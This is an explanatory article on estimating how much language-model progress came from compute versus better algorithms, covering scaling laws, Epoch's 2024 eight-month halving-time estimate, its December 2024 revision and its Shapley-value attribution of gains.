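# How much of language-model progress came from compute and how much from algorithms: the 2024 Epoch estimate and its Shapley-value attribution

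## How algorithmic progress was measured before 2024

Language models, which are programs that predict text, have improved partly because developers have made them larger and trained them on more text, which takes more computing power. Researchers have also found better designs and training methods, which produce a better model with the same computing power. How much of the improvement comes from each matters for forecasting. If most of it comes from scale, progress should slow when spending on chips slows. If most of it comes from better methods, the cost of reaching a given level of ability keeps falling even when budgets stay flat.

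*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated how much of language-model progress came from compute and how much from algorithms. The researchers worked at Epoch, which studies trends in AI, and at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Their method builds on two earlier studies of image recognition and on a 2022 equation that links a language model's error to its size and training data.

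### Loss, perplexity and training compute

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gives higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. The error on one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The average error over a text is called the cross-entropy loss, or simply the loss.

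Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in the next. The errors are 0.69 and 2.08, and the loss is their average, 1.39. Text benchmarks often report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the loss. Here the perplexity is 4, which means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better on both measures.

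Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) derived a rule of thumb for it in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Running a model on one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes C ≈ 6ND operations.

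Models of the same size can also differ in architecture. A recurrent network processes text one token at a time and stores what it has processed in a vector of fixed size. The LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network with gates that control what this vector keeps and drops. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which replaces recurrence with attention, an operation that relates tokens directly to one another. This change lets a computer train on many positions in parallel.

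### The Chinchilla scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted equation that predicts loss from the number of parameters and the amount of training data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 transformers, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted this one:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because natural text is not fully predictable. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and it shrinks as the model grows, at a rate set by the exponent α. The term B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens, and it shrinks as the data grows, at a rate set by β. The name Chinchilla comes from a model that the same researchers built to test their results.

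The published coefficients were inaccurate. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of a plot and refitted the equation. They found that the original paper had stopped its fitting procedure too early and rounded its exponents too coarsely. Their refitted equation is L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366.

Gopher and Chinchilla, two models trained with about the same compute, illustrate the equation. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the refitted coefficients, Gopher's size adds 0.05 to the irreducible loss and its limited data adds 0.13, for a total of 0.18. Chinchilla's size and data each add about 0.08, for a total of 0.16. Chinchilla should therefore have the lower loss, despite being smaller.

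Chinchilla also did better than Gopher in practice. On WikiText-103, a benchmark of Wikipedia articles, Hoffmann and colleagues measured a perplexity of 7.16 for Chinchilla and 7.75 for Gopher. They advised some caution because Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text, so its training data was more likely to include the test passages.

### Two ways to divide a compute budget

Training compute C is roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute has to trade parameters against tokens. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most of any increase in compute should go into model size, with N growing as C^0.73 and D as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, the model would be about 5.5 times larger and train on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that N and D should grow in equal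 proportion, each by about 3.2 times for ten times the compute. At the scales they studied, this comes to around 20 tokens per parameter, which made Gopher, with about one, far too large for its data.

Later work attributes most of the disagreement between the Kaplan and Chinchilla results to details of procedure. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reproduced the Kaplan result, then recovered the Chinchilla one by correcting the compute counted for the last layer, the length of the warm-up phase at the start of training, and the tuning of the optimiser at each scale. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) gives a simpler explanation: simulated runs based on the Chinchilla equation yield an exponent close to Kaplan's 0.73 when the models are as small as Kaplan's and the parameters that encode the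 vocabulary are left out.

The ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter has held up well. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that the reported parameter counts were ambiguous by as much as 15.2%, but that the ratio barely changed whichever count was used. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many developers deliberately train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter because small models are cheaper to run. The Chinchilla allocation minimises loss for a given training budget and doesn't account for running costs.

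Moving from the Kaplan to the Chinchilla allocation lowers the loss without extra compute, so it is an algorithmic improvement even though the architecture stays the same.

### Progress as compute saved

In some fields, researchers can measure hardware and software progress separately by running old programs on new machines and new programs on old ones. Ho and colleagues review several such comparisons. In linear programming, a standard type of optimisation problem, hardware became about 20 times faster between roughly 2001 and 2020. Better algorithms brought a further 9-fold speed-up, or 50-fold for problems where some variables must be whole numbers.

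Neural networks are harder to compare, because a newer network usually gives better results as well as running faster. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) pointed out that researchers mostly report record scores and ignore the compute needed to reach them. Scores also come in different units, and equal gains can differ greatly in difficulty. For example, raising accuracy from 94.99% to 99.99% is much harder than raising it from 89% to 94%. Hernandez and Brown therefore held performance constant and measured the compute needed to reach it, so a method that needs half as many operations is twice as efficient.

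Effective compute combines training compute and algorithmic progress in one number by multiplying the actual training compute by the efficiency gained from algorithms since a reference date. If algorithms are eight times as efficient as they were at that date, a run of 10^24 operations has an effective compute of 8 × 10^24. Hernandez and Brown estimated that the effective compute of the largest training runs rose 7.5 million-fold between 2012 and 2018, from 300,000 times more operations and a 25-fold gain in efficiency. They called this calculation speculative. It depends heavily on the assumption that the 25-fold gain, which was measured on image classifiers, also applied to the largest runs, which included game-playing and language systems.

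For a single innovation the corresponding quantity is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which compute would have to grow to give the same improvement. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, set out how to calculate it:

1. Train a model with compute C, without the innovation, and measure its performance.
2. Measure the performance of a model trained with the same compute that does use the innovation.
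3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the innovation would need to match that higher performance.
4. Divide C′ by C.

The third step often yields only a lower bound. Toolformer, a fairly small language model trained to use a calculator and a search engine, beat the much larger GPT-3 on several tests of facts and arithmetic. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-3 used 20 times as much training compute as Toolformer, so the gain on those tests was more than 20-fold. The gain could be far smaller on a test where a calculator doesn't help. It can also change with model size, and Davidson and colleagues calculated it only at the scale where each innovation first appeared.

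### Retraining image classifiers

Hernandez and Brown, then at OpenAI, applied the fixed-performance measure to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their target was the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the wave of interest in neural networks. Their version of AlexNet put the right label among its top five guesses 79.1% of the time. They trained open-source versions of later networks with mostly standard settings and recorded how many operations each needed to reach the target. For EfficientNet, the newest of the 16 networks, they used figures from its developers.

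The compute needed to train a model to AlexNet's accuracy fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, equivalent to halving every 16 months. Moore's law, the historical trend in chip efficiency, would have given an 11-fold gain over the same period. The 44-fold drop came from EfficientNet going through the training images only 4 times, compared with 90 for AlexNet, and using about half as many operations per image.

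Newer networks did not always need less compute to reach a given accuracy. VGG-11, a 2014 network that ends up more accurate than AlexNet, needed about 1.4 times as much compute to reach AlexNet's accuracy. Its advantage appears only at higher accuracy targets.

The 44-fold estimate is also uncertain. After 62 passes through the training data, AlexNet was within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy. If its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold. A smoother schedule for the learning rate, which sets the size of each training adjustment, often raised the measured efficiency of the newer networks by a factor of two to four. Hernandez and Brown thought their approach understated progress because it gives no credit for reaching a level of performance for the first time.

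They also measured progress in language, but with only one pair of systems. In English-to-French translation, the transformer matched the quality of an LSTM-based system from three years earlier with 61 times less compute, a much faster rate of progress than in vision.

### Fitting a trend to published results

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, objected that the measured rate of progress depends on the accuracy target. An old design might need almost unlimited compute to match the best current models, which makes algorithms seem to explain all the progress. By their estimates, the compute needed for 60% accuracy (counting only the top guess) halved every 7.7 months, and the compute needed for 88% halved every 0.7 months. Most of that difference arises above 80%, since the halving time hardly changes between 60% and 80%. This fits with Hernandez and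 Brown's check at a second, higher target, where they found a halving time of 17 months instead of 16.

Erdil and Besiroglu avoided choosing a target by fitting an equation to the published results of roughly a hundred ImageNet models. Accuracy in the equation is the product of two S-shaped curves, one for effective compute and one for effective data. Effective compute and effective data each grow with the physical quantity and with the calendar year. The yearly term represents algorithmic progress, so they attribute to algorithms any improvement associated with a later publication date after accounting for compute and data.

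At the central estimates, a year of algorithmic progress was equivalent to multiplying compute by about 2.8, which means the compute needed halved every eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu's headline figure of nine months is the average over many resampled versions of the dataset, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 25 months. Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 16 months is well within that interval.

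To divide the credit they used Shapley values, which average a factor's contribution over every order in which one could add the factors. They did this for 11 pairs of older and newer models. Four of the pairs show how far the shares vary:

| Older and newer model | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 | 70.6% | 29.3% | no increase |
| AlexNet to ViT-H/14 | 43.7% | 44.4% | 11.9% |
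| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 24.9% | 49.8% | 25.4% |
| ResNeXt-101 to ViT-e | 30.3% | 41.6% | 28.1% |

Erdil and Besiroglu summarised the shares as 25–70% for algorithms and 30–55% for compute, and Ho and colleagues later added 10–30% for data. The figures for individual pairs of models support these ranges, except that the highest share for compute is 49.8% rather than 55%. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* reduces the ranges to a single split of about 45% compute, 45% algorithms and 10% data. This split fits the step from AlexNet to ViT-H/14 well but fits the steps from ResNeXt-101 badly, because algorithms account for less of those steps and data for much more. Any single split therefore depends on which two models one compares.

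Hernandez and Brown also controlled their comparisons more tightly than Erdil and Besiroglu did. They kept the images, the target and most of the training settings the same, so a difference in compute between two of their runs comes largely from the design of the network. This method requires a new training run for every model, and it still doesn't isolate network design completely. An old network retrained with current software benefits from later improvements in that software, which is one reason Erdil and Besiroglu left re-implementations out of their data.

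Published results are easy to collect, cover many more models and show each one at the scale its designers chose. But two models published years apart usually differ in architecture, training method, data and tuning effort, and the newer one is often larger too. Researchers who fit a trend to these results have to separate the effects of these differences statistically. Erdil and Besiroglu had so few data points that they could do this only by limiting the coefficients to a plausible range in advance and assuming a constant rate of progress. They warned against reading their result as evidence that the rate was constant. Ho and colleagues adopted this approach for language models, because retraining dozens of large systems would have cost far more than retraining image classifiers did.

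## The 2024 estimate that the compute needed halves about every eight months

Ho and colleagues published their estimate as a preprint in March 2024 and again, with corrected data, at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in December 2024. Both versions put the halving time at about eight months, but the individual estimates behind that figure changed, and the stated uncertainty is much wider in the conference version.

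### The data

Ho and colleagues gathered about 400 language models from some 200 papers, and did the scoring themselves for 25 of them. The scores are perplexities on three benchmarks: WikiText-103, WikiText-2 and Penn Treebank, an older collection of newspaper text. The two WikiText benchmarks have the same test articles, but WikiText-103 has a much larger training set and vocabulary. Researchers had reported results on all three for years, so Ho and colleagues could compare models from 2012 with models from 2023.

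A model was usable only if its perplexity, publication date, number of parameters and training dataset size were known. That left 231 models. Slightly under half were transformers, and most of the rest were recurrent networks. Their training compute spans more than eight orders of magnitude, but about 80% of the models with known training compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 operations.

Ho and colleagues left out models with an unusual relationship between size, data and loss, such as models that look up passages in a database while predicting and small models trained to imitate larger ones.

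They also limited the main analysis to three models per paper. The paper on Meta's OPT models had originally supplied 14. Models from the same paper tend to share code, data and tuning, so treating them as independent evidence would make the result look more certain than it is.

### Adding time to the scaling law

The starting point is the Chinchilla scaling law, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters and D the amount of training data. Ho and colleagues assumed that better algorithms make each parameter and each token more useful, at a steady exponential rate. A model published at date Y, with Y₀ as the reference date, then has these effective quantities:

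N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Here a and b are the yearly growth rates of parameter efficiency and data efficiency. Putting N_eff and D_eff into the scaling law in place of N and D gives the equation they fitted:

L = E + (A/N^α) × e^(−α_year(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) × e^(−β_year(Y − Y₀))

The new coefficients, α_year = α × a and β_year = β × b, are the yearly rates at which the two error terms shrink when N and D stay the same. In the preprint, β_year is 0.036, so the data term falls by about 3.5% a year. Because the exponent β is only 0.040, a developer would need about 2.5 times as much data to get the same reduction.

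Like Erdil and Besiroglu's equation for image classifiers, this equation represents algorithmic progress only by the passage of time, with no terms for architectures or training methods. Better training data therefore also counts as algorithmic progress.

The equation also gives every developer the same efficiency at any given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objected that this means no company can have better algorithms than another in the same year. Anson Ho, the 2024 paper's first author, agreed in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that the assumption is clearly false.

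Ho and colleagues tried a simpler equation that replaces N and D with total compute. They rejected it because it predicts that any two models trained with the same compute will perform equally well. A model with a single parameter trained on 10^24 tokens would match one with 10^12 parameters trained on 10^12 tokens. The compute-only equation also gave implausibly short halving times of one to five months.

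### Choosing among 90 specifications

The general equation leaves several choices open. Each benchmark could have its own constants, exponents or rate of progress. Progress could affect only parameters, only data, or both, and it could change the exponents instead of multiplying the terms. Ho and colleagues fitted 15 such variants, each with six strengths of a penalty that pulls coefficients towards zero, for a total of 90 specifications.

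They compared these by leave-one-out cross-validation. They removed one language model from the data, fitted the equation to the rest and predicted the missing model's loss. After repeating this for every model, they averaged the squared errors.

Ho and colleagues' preferred equation, number 7 of the 15, gives each benchmark its own A and B but uses the same exponents and yearly rates for all three. It sets the irreducible loss E to zero because they could not get a plausible value for it from the data. Its test error in the preprint was 0.049. Equation 10, which has separate yearly rates for each benchmark, had an error only 0.0001 lower, and they chose equation 7 because it is simpler and gives a single halving time.

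Equations with no term for algorithmic progress had test errors of 0.063 to 0.067. The publication date therefore helps to predict a model's loss, though the prediction depends mostly on N and D. A squared error of 0.049 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.22 in the loss, or roughly 25% in perplexity. Ho and colleagues estimate that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by only about 10%. The method needs many models because the typical error for a single model is as large as the effect of two years of progress.

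In Ho and colleagues' conference version, equation 7 has a test error of 0.047 to 0.048, depending on the penalty. The best equation without progress over time has an error of 0.057, which is closer to equation 7's than before. That equation gives transformers their own exponents, so part of the effect attributed to the date probably comes from the switch to transformers.

Ho and colleagues found little evidence of progress through changing exponents. The equation that allowed only this kind of progress predicted about as badly as the equations with no progress. When they allowed both changing exponents and yearly multipliers, nearly all the estimated progress came from the multipliers.

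### From coefficients to a halving time

The halving time follows from four fitted coefficients, which in the preprint are α_year = 0.004, α = 0.068, β_year = 0.036 and β = 0.040.

1. Dividing each yearly coefficient by its exponent gives the growth rates of efficiency. For parameters this is 0.004/0.068 = 0.06 a year, and for data 0.036/0.040 = 0.90 a year.
2. Training compute is about 6ND, so the growth rates of N_eff and D_eff add up to the growth rate of effective compute, 0.96 a year.
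3. Effective compute doubles when e^(0.96T) = 2, so T = ln 2/0.96 = 0.72 years, or 8.7 months.

Doubling effective compute with the same hardware is the same as halving the compute needed for a fixed loss. The reported median halving time is 8.4 months. It differs slightly from 8.7 months because the coefficients above are rounded and the median comes from 100 refits, each on a random resample of the data. The spread of those refits gives the 95% interval, 4.5 to 14.3 months.

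Adding the two growth rates ignores how a developer would best divide extra compute between parameters and data. Ho and colleagues therefore also did a calculation that assumes the optimal division, and found that algorithmic progress would take 8.6 months to lower the loss as much as doubling compute would.

The result is sensitive to the exponents, because they are small and the calculation divides by them. Experiments that vary data while keeping the algorithm fixed give a β of about 0.37, nine times the preprint's value. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the range of their data. Most of their models use amounts of compute at which the Kaplan and Chinchilla curves have similar slopes, so large and small exponents are hard to distinguish. Whitfill suspects selection bias instead.

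Setting E to zero could also make the exponents too small, since the fitted curve then has no floor. Ho and colleagues put little weight on this explanation because the exponents barely changed when they added an irreducible loss, and the halving time was 8.8 months. But they estimated an irreducible loss of about zero for WikiText-103, which can't be right for natural text. The refitted equation was therefore almost the same as the original, so the result is weak evidence of what a realistic value of E would do.

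### The revision of December 2024

The estimates changed between the two versions as follows. All intervals are 95% intervals, in months.

| Estimate | Preprint | Conference version |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred equation | 8.4 (4.5–14.3) | 6.1 (2.4–14.8) |
| Several equations combined | 7.8 (1.5–17.6) | 7.5 (0.9–24.6) |

Ho and colleagues give two causes. They rechecked the data and corrected errors, and they changed how they combine equations. The preprint pooled the ten specifications with the lowest test errors, so one equation could appear several times with different penalties. The conference version includes each equation once, with its best penalty. This brings in more kinds of equation and better represents the disagreement between them.

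Most of the drop from 8.4 to 6.1 months comes from the data exponent β, which fell from 0.040 to 0.030 with the corrected data. β_year hardly changed, rising from 0.036 to 0.038. Changing only β in the calculation above shortens the halving time from 8.7 to 6.6 months, so a change of 0.01 in the exponent makes measured progress about a third faster. Ho and colleagues point out that the revised estimate is still well within the preprint's interval.

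The intervals in the two abstracts are not directly comparable. The preprint's abstract gives a 95% interval of "around 5 to 14 months" from the preferred equation. The conference abstract gives "around 2 to 22 months", which is a 90% interval from the combined estimate. The body of the conference version mislabels that interval, 1.7 to 22.5 months, as 95%. An appendix describes it as a 90% interval, and a footnote gives the 95% interval as 0.9 to 24.6 months. The conference version's headline of eight months also comes from the combined estimate, which is 7.5 months, since the preferred equation gives 6.1. Epoch AI's summary of the paper still has the preprint's range of 5 to 14 months.

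A halving time of 7.5 months means the compute needed falls about 3-fold a year. It would fall 1.4-fold a year with a halving time of 22.5 months, and more than 130-fold with one of 1.7 months. Ho and colleagues are sceptical of the very fast rates and say they report them for transparency.

Ho and colleagues also made a rougher estimate without the equation, by taking a well-known model and looking for later ones that reached similar perplexity with less compute. In the preprint, the compute needed to match Megatron-LM, a 2019 transformer from Nvidia, halved every 14.9 months. The halving times were 5.9 months for GPT-2 and 6.9 for Gopher. The conference version has only two comparisons, 11.7 months for Megatron-LM and 16.6 for ALiBi, a later transformer. Both are above the preferred equation's 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months but within the combined interval. Each comparison uses only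 a handful of models and depends on the chosen level of performance, so they do not rely on these estimates. The comparisons still give some reason to prefer the slower half of the combined range.

### Parameter efficiency and data efficiency

The worked example attributes almost all algorithmic progress to better use of data. The evidence for that split is weak. In the preprint, the 95% interval runs from −0.058 to 0.032 for α_year and from −0.002 to 0.080 for β_year, so either could be zero.

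Resamples of the data that yield a higher β_year tend to yield a lower α_year, because both error terms depend on the publication date and the fit can explain a fall in loss by shrinking either one. Some resamples yield a negative α_year, which would mean that newer models use their parameters less efficiently. The sum of the two coefficients is more stable and was positive in about 95% of 1,000 resamples. The results therefore support a combined rate of progress much better than any division of it between parameters and data.

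### What counts as training data

Many older models were trained for dozens or even hundreds of epochs, or passes through a small dataset. Ho and colleagues defined D as the size of the dataset, regardless of the number of epochs. They also tested counting every token seen during training, including repeats, and counting repeated tokens at a discount. Experiments by Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2025) support the discount. Up to four epochs on the same data worked almost as well as fresh data, but the value of further repetition eventually fell to zero.

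The number of epochs was unknown for roughly 100 models. Ho and colleagues either dropped these models or assumed they were trained for a single epoch. The table gives the resulting halving times in months, with 95% intervals.

| Definition of D | Preprint | Conference version |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset size | 8.4 (4.5–14.3) | 6.1 (2.6–14.8) |
| Tokens seen, unknown dropped | 3.5 (1.4–20.9) | 3.0 (0.9–22.0) |
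| Tokens seen, unknown set to one epoch | 9.1 (4.8–16.9) | 1.7 (−7.3–20.2) |
| Discounted tokens, unknown dropped | 5.7 (1.7–28.0) | 3.4 (0.9–10.9) |
| Discounted tokens, unknown set to one epoch | 9.2 (4.8–18.1) | 5.8 (2.4–16.4) |

A negative halving time means the compute needed rose over time. When counting tokens seen and setting unknown epoch counts to one, the conference version therefore finds no statistically significant progress. The preprint had found a clear halving time of 9.1 months under the same definition, so the corrections to the data made this check much less reassuring.

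Ho and colleagues attribute the problem to the assumption of a single epoch, because it disappears when they drop the affected models. Under that assumption, a model that went through its data 100 times would be counted as having seen only a hundredth of the tokens it was trained on. They also argue that counting every repeat at full value is wrong, because some papers report 100 to 1,000 epochs. These are good reasons to distrust that row of the table. But the other rows of the conference version still range from 3.0 to 6.1 months, so the definition of D alone can change the central estimate by a factor of two.

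Using dataset size also has a drawback. Actual training compute grows with every epoch, but under this definition it is the same for 4 epochs as for 90. In Hernandez and Brown's image experiments, much of the gain came from training for fewer epochs. A language model that reached the same loss on the same dataset in fewer epochs would not count as progress under this definition.

### Differences in how researchers scored the models

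Perplexity also depends on how researchers prepare the text and run the test. If their practices changed over the years in ways that lowered perplexity, the equation would count the drop as algorithmic progress.

One such choice is tokenisation. Switching from whole words to pieces of words lowered one LSTM's perplexity by about 30% with no other change. When Ho and colleagues added a term for vocabulary size to the equation, they estimated a halving time of 8.0 months in the preprint and 5.5 months in the conference version, close to the main results. They think the effect is small because most models tested on the same benchmark have similar vocabularies, typically about 10,000 tokens for Penn Treebank and 268,000 for WikiText-103.

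Context length, the amount of preceding text a model can use for each prediction, is a larger concern. Longer contexts make the next token easier to predict, and contexts have grown over time. Ho and colleagues did not control for this growth. They roughly estimate that longer contexts may have lowered the loss each year by 10–60% as much as algorithmic progress did. They regard this mostly as part of algorithmic progress, since several recent innovations were designed to make long contexts practical. If so, the halving time stands, but a good part of the progress it measures may come from longer contexts rather than better use of the same context.

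The choice of training text also affects benchmark results. Two of the three benchmarks consist of Wikipedia articles, so a model trained on Wikipedia has an advantage on them. In one experiment with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training data, without increasing its total size, lowered WikiText perplexity from 8.27 to 5.59. If algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by 10% a year, that drop is equivalent to more than three years of progress.

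For the conference version, Ho and colleagues sorted the models by whether their training data included the benchmark's training and test text. About 85% had trained on the training text only and 2% on neither. The remaining 13% or so had also trained on the test text, which can inflate their scores. A fit to the 85% alone gave a halving time of 5.7 months, with a 90% interval of 1.7 to 12.6, so training on test text doesn't seem to explain the result. The check can't separate better algorithms from better training data in general.

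Ho and colleagues argue more broadly that changes in scoring are too small to explain a 10% fall in perplexity every year. Some of these changes are 10% or larger, but a one-off change can't produce the whole trend unless another of similar size follows each year.

Two or three models from one paper can still be too similar to count as separate evidence. Ho and colleagues therefore also put all the models back in and estimated the correlation between the errors of models from the same paper, which was about 0.45. This check gave a halving time of 8.1 months in the preprint but 4.5 months in the conference version, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 9.9 months.

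### Changes of pace

Ho and colleagues assumed in their equation that algorithms improved at a constant rate from 2012 to 2023. To test this, they let the rate change at a cutoff date, and repeated the fit with cutoffs at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after every cutoff, but the difference was large only for 2017, the year the transformer appeared. They found no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, but could not rule out a smaller one. The earlier rate is especially uncertain because there are few results from before 2017.

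The preprint of "Algorithmic progress in language models" also estimates progress without transformers. Excluding them left only about half the data, and the estimated halving time of 8.8 months had a 95% interval from −30.6 to 34.8 months. There are therefore too few published results to show whether older architectures were improving at a similar pace.

Tamay Besiroglu, the paper's other lead researcher, told MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, that he preferred the explanation that algorithms had improved at a roughly constant rate while compute increased greatly. The cutoff test is compatible with that explanation, but also with a moderate speedup or slowdown in algorithmic progress.

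## How the 2024 paper divides credit between scaling and algorithms

Ho and colleagues also used their fitted equation to estimate how much of the improvement between an older and a newer model came from scaling and how much from algorithms. The halving time alone isn't enough to calculate this split, because the share due to algorithms also depends on how much developers increased parameters and data over the same period.

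### Why the split depends on the order

To compare two models, one can change the equation's inputs (parameters, training data and publication date) one at a time from the old model's values to the new model's, and record how much the predicted perplexity falls at each step. The drops always add up to the same total, but the size of each depends on the order of the changes. For example, six years of better algorithms lower perplexity by more points in a small model, which starts with a higher perplexity, than in a large one. There is no correct order, so the equation doesn't give a unique split between scaling and algorithms.

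Like Erdil and Besiroglu in their study of image classifiers, Ho and colleagues used Shapley values, which average over every possible order. For factor i out of n factors, the Shapley value is:

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other factors, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of factors in S. The term v(S) is the fall in perplexity when only the factors in S change to their new values, so the second bracket is the additional fall from also changing factor i. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the factors in which exactly those in S come before i.

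Erdil and Besiroglu point out that the Shapley value is the only way of dividing credit that has certain desirable properties at once. For example, the shares add up to the whole improvement, and two factors with the same effect get equal shares.

The 2024 paper divides credit among four factors. The share for scaling combines parameter scaling and data scaling, which are the increases in parameter count (N) and training data (D). The share for algorithms combines parameter efficiency and data efficiency, which change with a model's publication date.

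### A worked example

The following example uses two hypothetical models and the conference version's coefficients for WikiText-103. The starting model has the smallest N and D to which Ho and colleagues scaled their equation. Its parameter term is e^0.903 = 2.467 and its data term is e^0.791 = 2.206, which gives a loss of 4.673 and a perplexity of about 107.

Three things then change:

1. N grows 100-fold. With an exponent of 0.083, this multiplies the parameter term by 100^−0.083 = 0.682.
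2. D grows 100-fold. With an exponent of 0.030, this multiplies the data term by 100^−0.030 = 0.871.
3. Six years pass. At a yearly rate of 0.038, data efficiency multiplies the data term by e^(−0.038 × 6) = 0.796. The estimated rate for parameter efficiency is −0.001, and the example sets it to zero.

The table gives the prediction for every combination of these changes.

| What changes | Parameter term | Data term | Loss | Perplexity |
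|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.467 | 2.206 | 4.673 | 106.97 |
| Parameters | 1.683 | 2.206 | 3.889 | 48.86 |
| Data | 2.467 | 1.921 | 4.388 | 80.48 |
| Algorithms | 2.467 | 1.756 | 4.223 | 68.23 |
| Parameters and data | 1.683 | 1.921 | 3.604 | 36.76 |
| Parameters and algorithms | 1.683 | 1.756 | 3.439 | 31.16 |
| Data and algorithms | 2.467 | 1.529 | 3.996 | 54.40 |
| All three | 1.683 | 1.529 | 3.213 | 24.85 |

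Perplexity falls by 82.1 in total. Algorithms lower it by 38.7 if they come first, which is 47% of the fall, but by only 11.9, or 15%, if they come last. They lower it by 17.7 if they come after parameters but before data, and by 26.1 if they come after data but before parameters.

Parameters, data and algorithms can be added in six orders. Algorithms come first in two, last in two, and in the middle in two, once after parameters and once after data. Their Shapley value is therefore (2 × 38.7 + 17.7 + 26.1 + 2 × 11.9)/6 = 24.2, or 29% of the fall. The same calculation gives 52% for parameters and 19% for data.

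Most of the dependence on order comes from measuring the improvement in perplexity. Dividing the fall in loss instead gives algorithms 31% when they are counted first and 27% when they are counted last, and their Shapley share is still 29%. Erdil and Besiroglu ran a similar check on their image classifiers by converting accuracy to log-odds, and the shares moved by less than three percentage points.

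### The shares for real models

Ho and colleagues calculated shares for 12 pairs of well-known models. The earlier model in each pair is a 2012 recurrent network (RNN), a 2016 LSTM or a 2018 transformer, and the later models include GPT-2 (2019) and Gopher (2021). The table gives percentages for parameter scaling, data scaling and algorithms, in that order. The preprint's figures for algorithms are the sum of parameter efficiency and data efficiency. The conference version leaves out parameter efficiency because it was almost always 0%.

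| Older and newer model | Preprint | Conference version |
|---|---|---|
| RNN to LSTM | 12.7 / 46.5 / 40.8 | 16.9 / 40.4 / 43.8 |
| RNN to transformer | 40.8 / 26.3 / 32.9 | 48.1 / 20.6 / 32.1 |
| RNN to GPT-2 | 42.9 / 32.5 / 24.6 | 47.7 / 20.1 / 32.9 |
| RNN to GPT-3 | 48.6 / 32.4 / 18.9 | 50.2 / 26.0 / 24.4 |
| RNN to Gopher | 48.4 / 29.8 / 21.8 | 54.8 / 24.0 / 21.7 |
| LSTM to transformer | 79.3 / 0.0 / 20.8 | 82.6 / 0.0 / 17.9 |
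| LSTM to GPT-2 | 65.8 / 21.2 / 13.0 | 72.1 / 16.1 / 12.1 |
| LSTM to GPT-3 | 64.1 / 25.2 / 10.7 | 69.9 / 20.0 / 10.3 |
| LSTM to Gopher | 63.2 / 22.3 / 14.5 | 68.8 / 17.6 / 13.9 |
| Transformer to GPT-2 | 48.7 / 46.3 / 4.9 | 56.8 / 38.2 / 5.0 |
| Transformer to GPT-3 | 56.8 / 35.9 / 7.2 | 63.1 / 29.7 / 7.4 |
| Transformer to Gopher | 56.1 / 31.1 / 12.8 | 61.9 / 25.4 / 12.9 |

The paper's best-known result is that scaling accounts for 60–95% of the gains and algorithms for 5–40%. These ranges match the preprint's table, where the share for algorithms runs from 4.9% to 40.8%. In the conference version, the highest share for algorithms is 43.8%, but Ho and colleagues left the headline ranges unchanged.

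The ranges show how much the point estimate of the share differs between pairs of models, and are not confidence intervals. The conference version describes the table as illustrative for this reason. The uncertainty for a single pair can be just as large. In the worked example, the share for algorithms is 29%, but it would be 17% or 43% if the yearly rate of 0.038 were at either end of its 90% interval (0.017 to 0.082) and the other coefficients stayed the same.

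### What the shares measure

The step from the LSTM to the transformer was a major change of architecture, yet algorithms get only 18–21% of the credit for it. The equation represents algorithms only by date, so it applies the average rate of progress to the two years between the models. An LSTM published in 2018 with the same N and D as the transformer would have received the same share. The table therefore can't show how much any particular invention contributed.

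The boundary between scaling and algorithms also depends on how the equation is set up. Adding training data counts as scaling, but improving its quality counts as algorithmic progress. A better balance between parameters (N) and data (D) counts as scaling because it affects the equation only through N and D. The benefit of the Chinchilla allocation would therefore appear under scaling in the Shapley analysis, even though the paper defines it as an algorithmic improvement.

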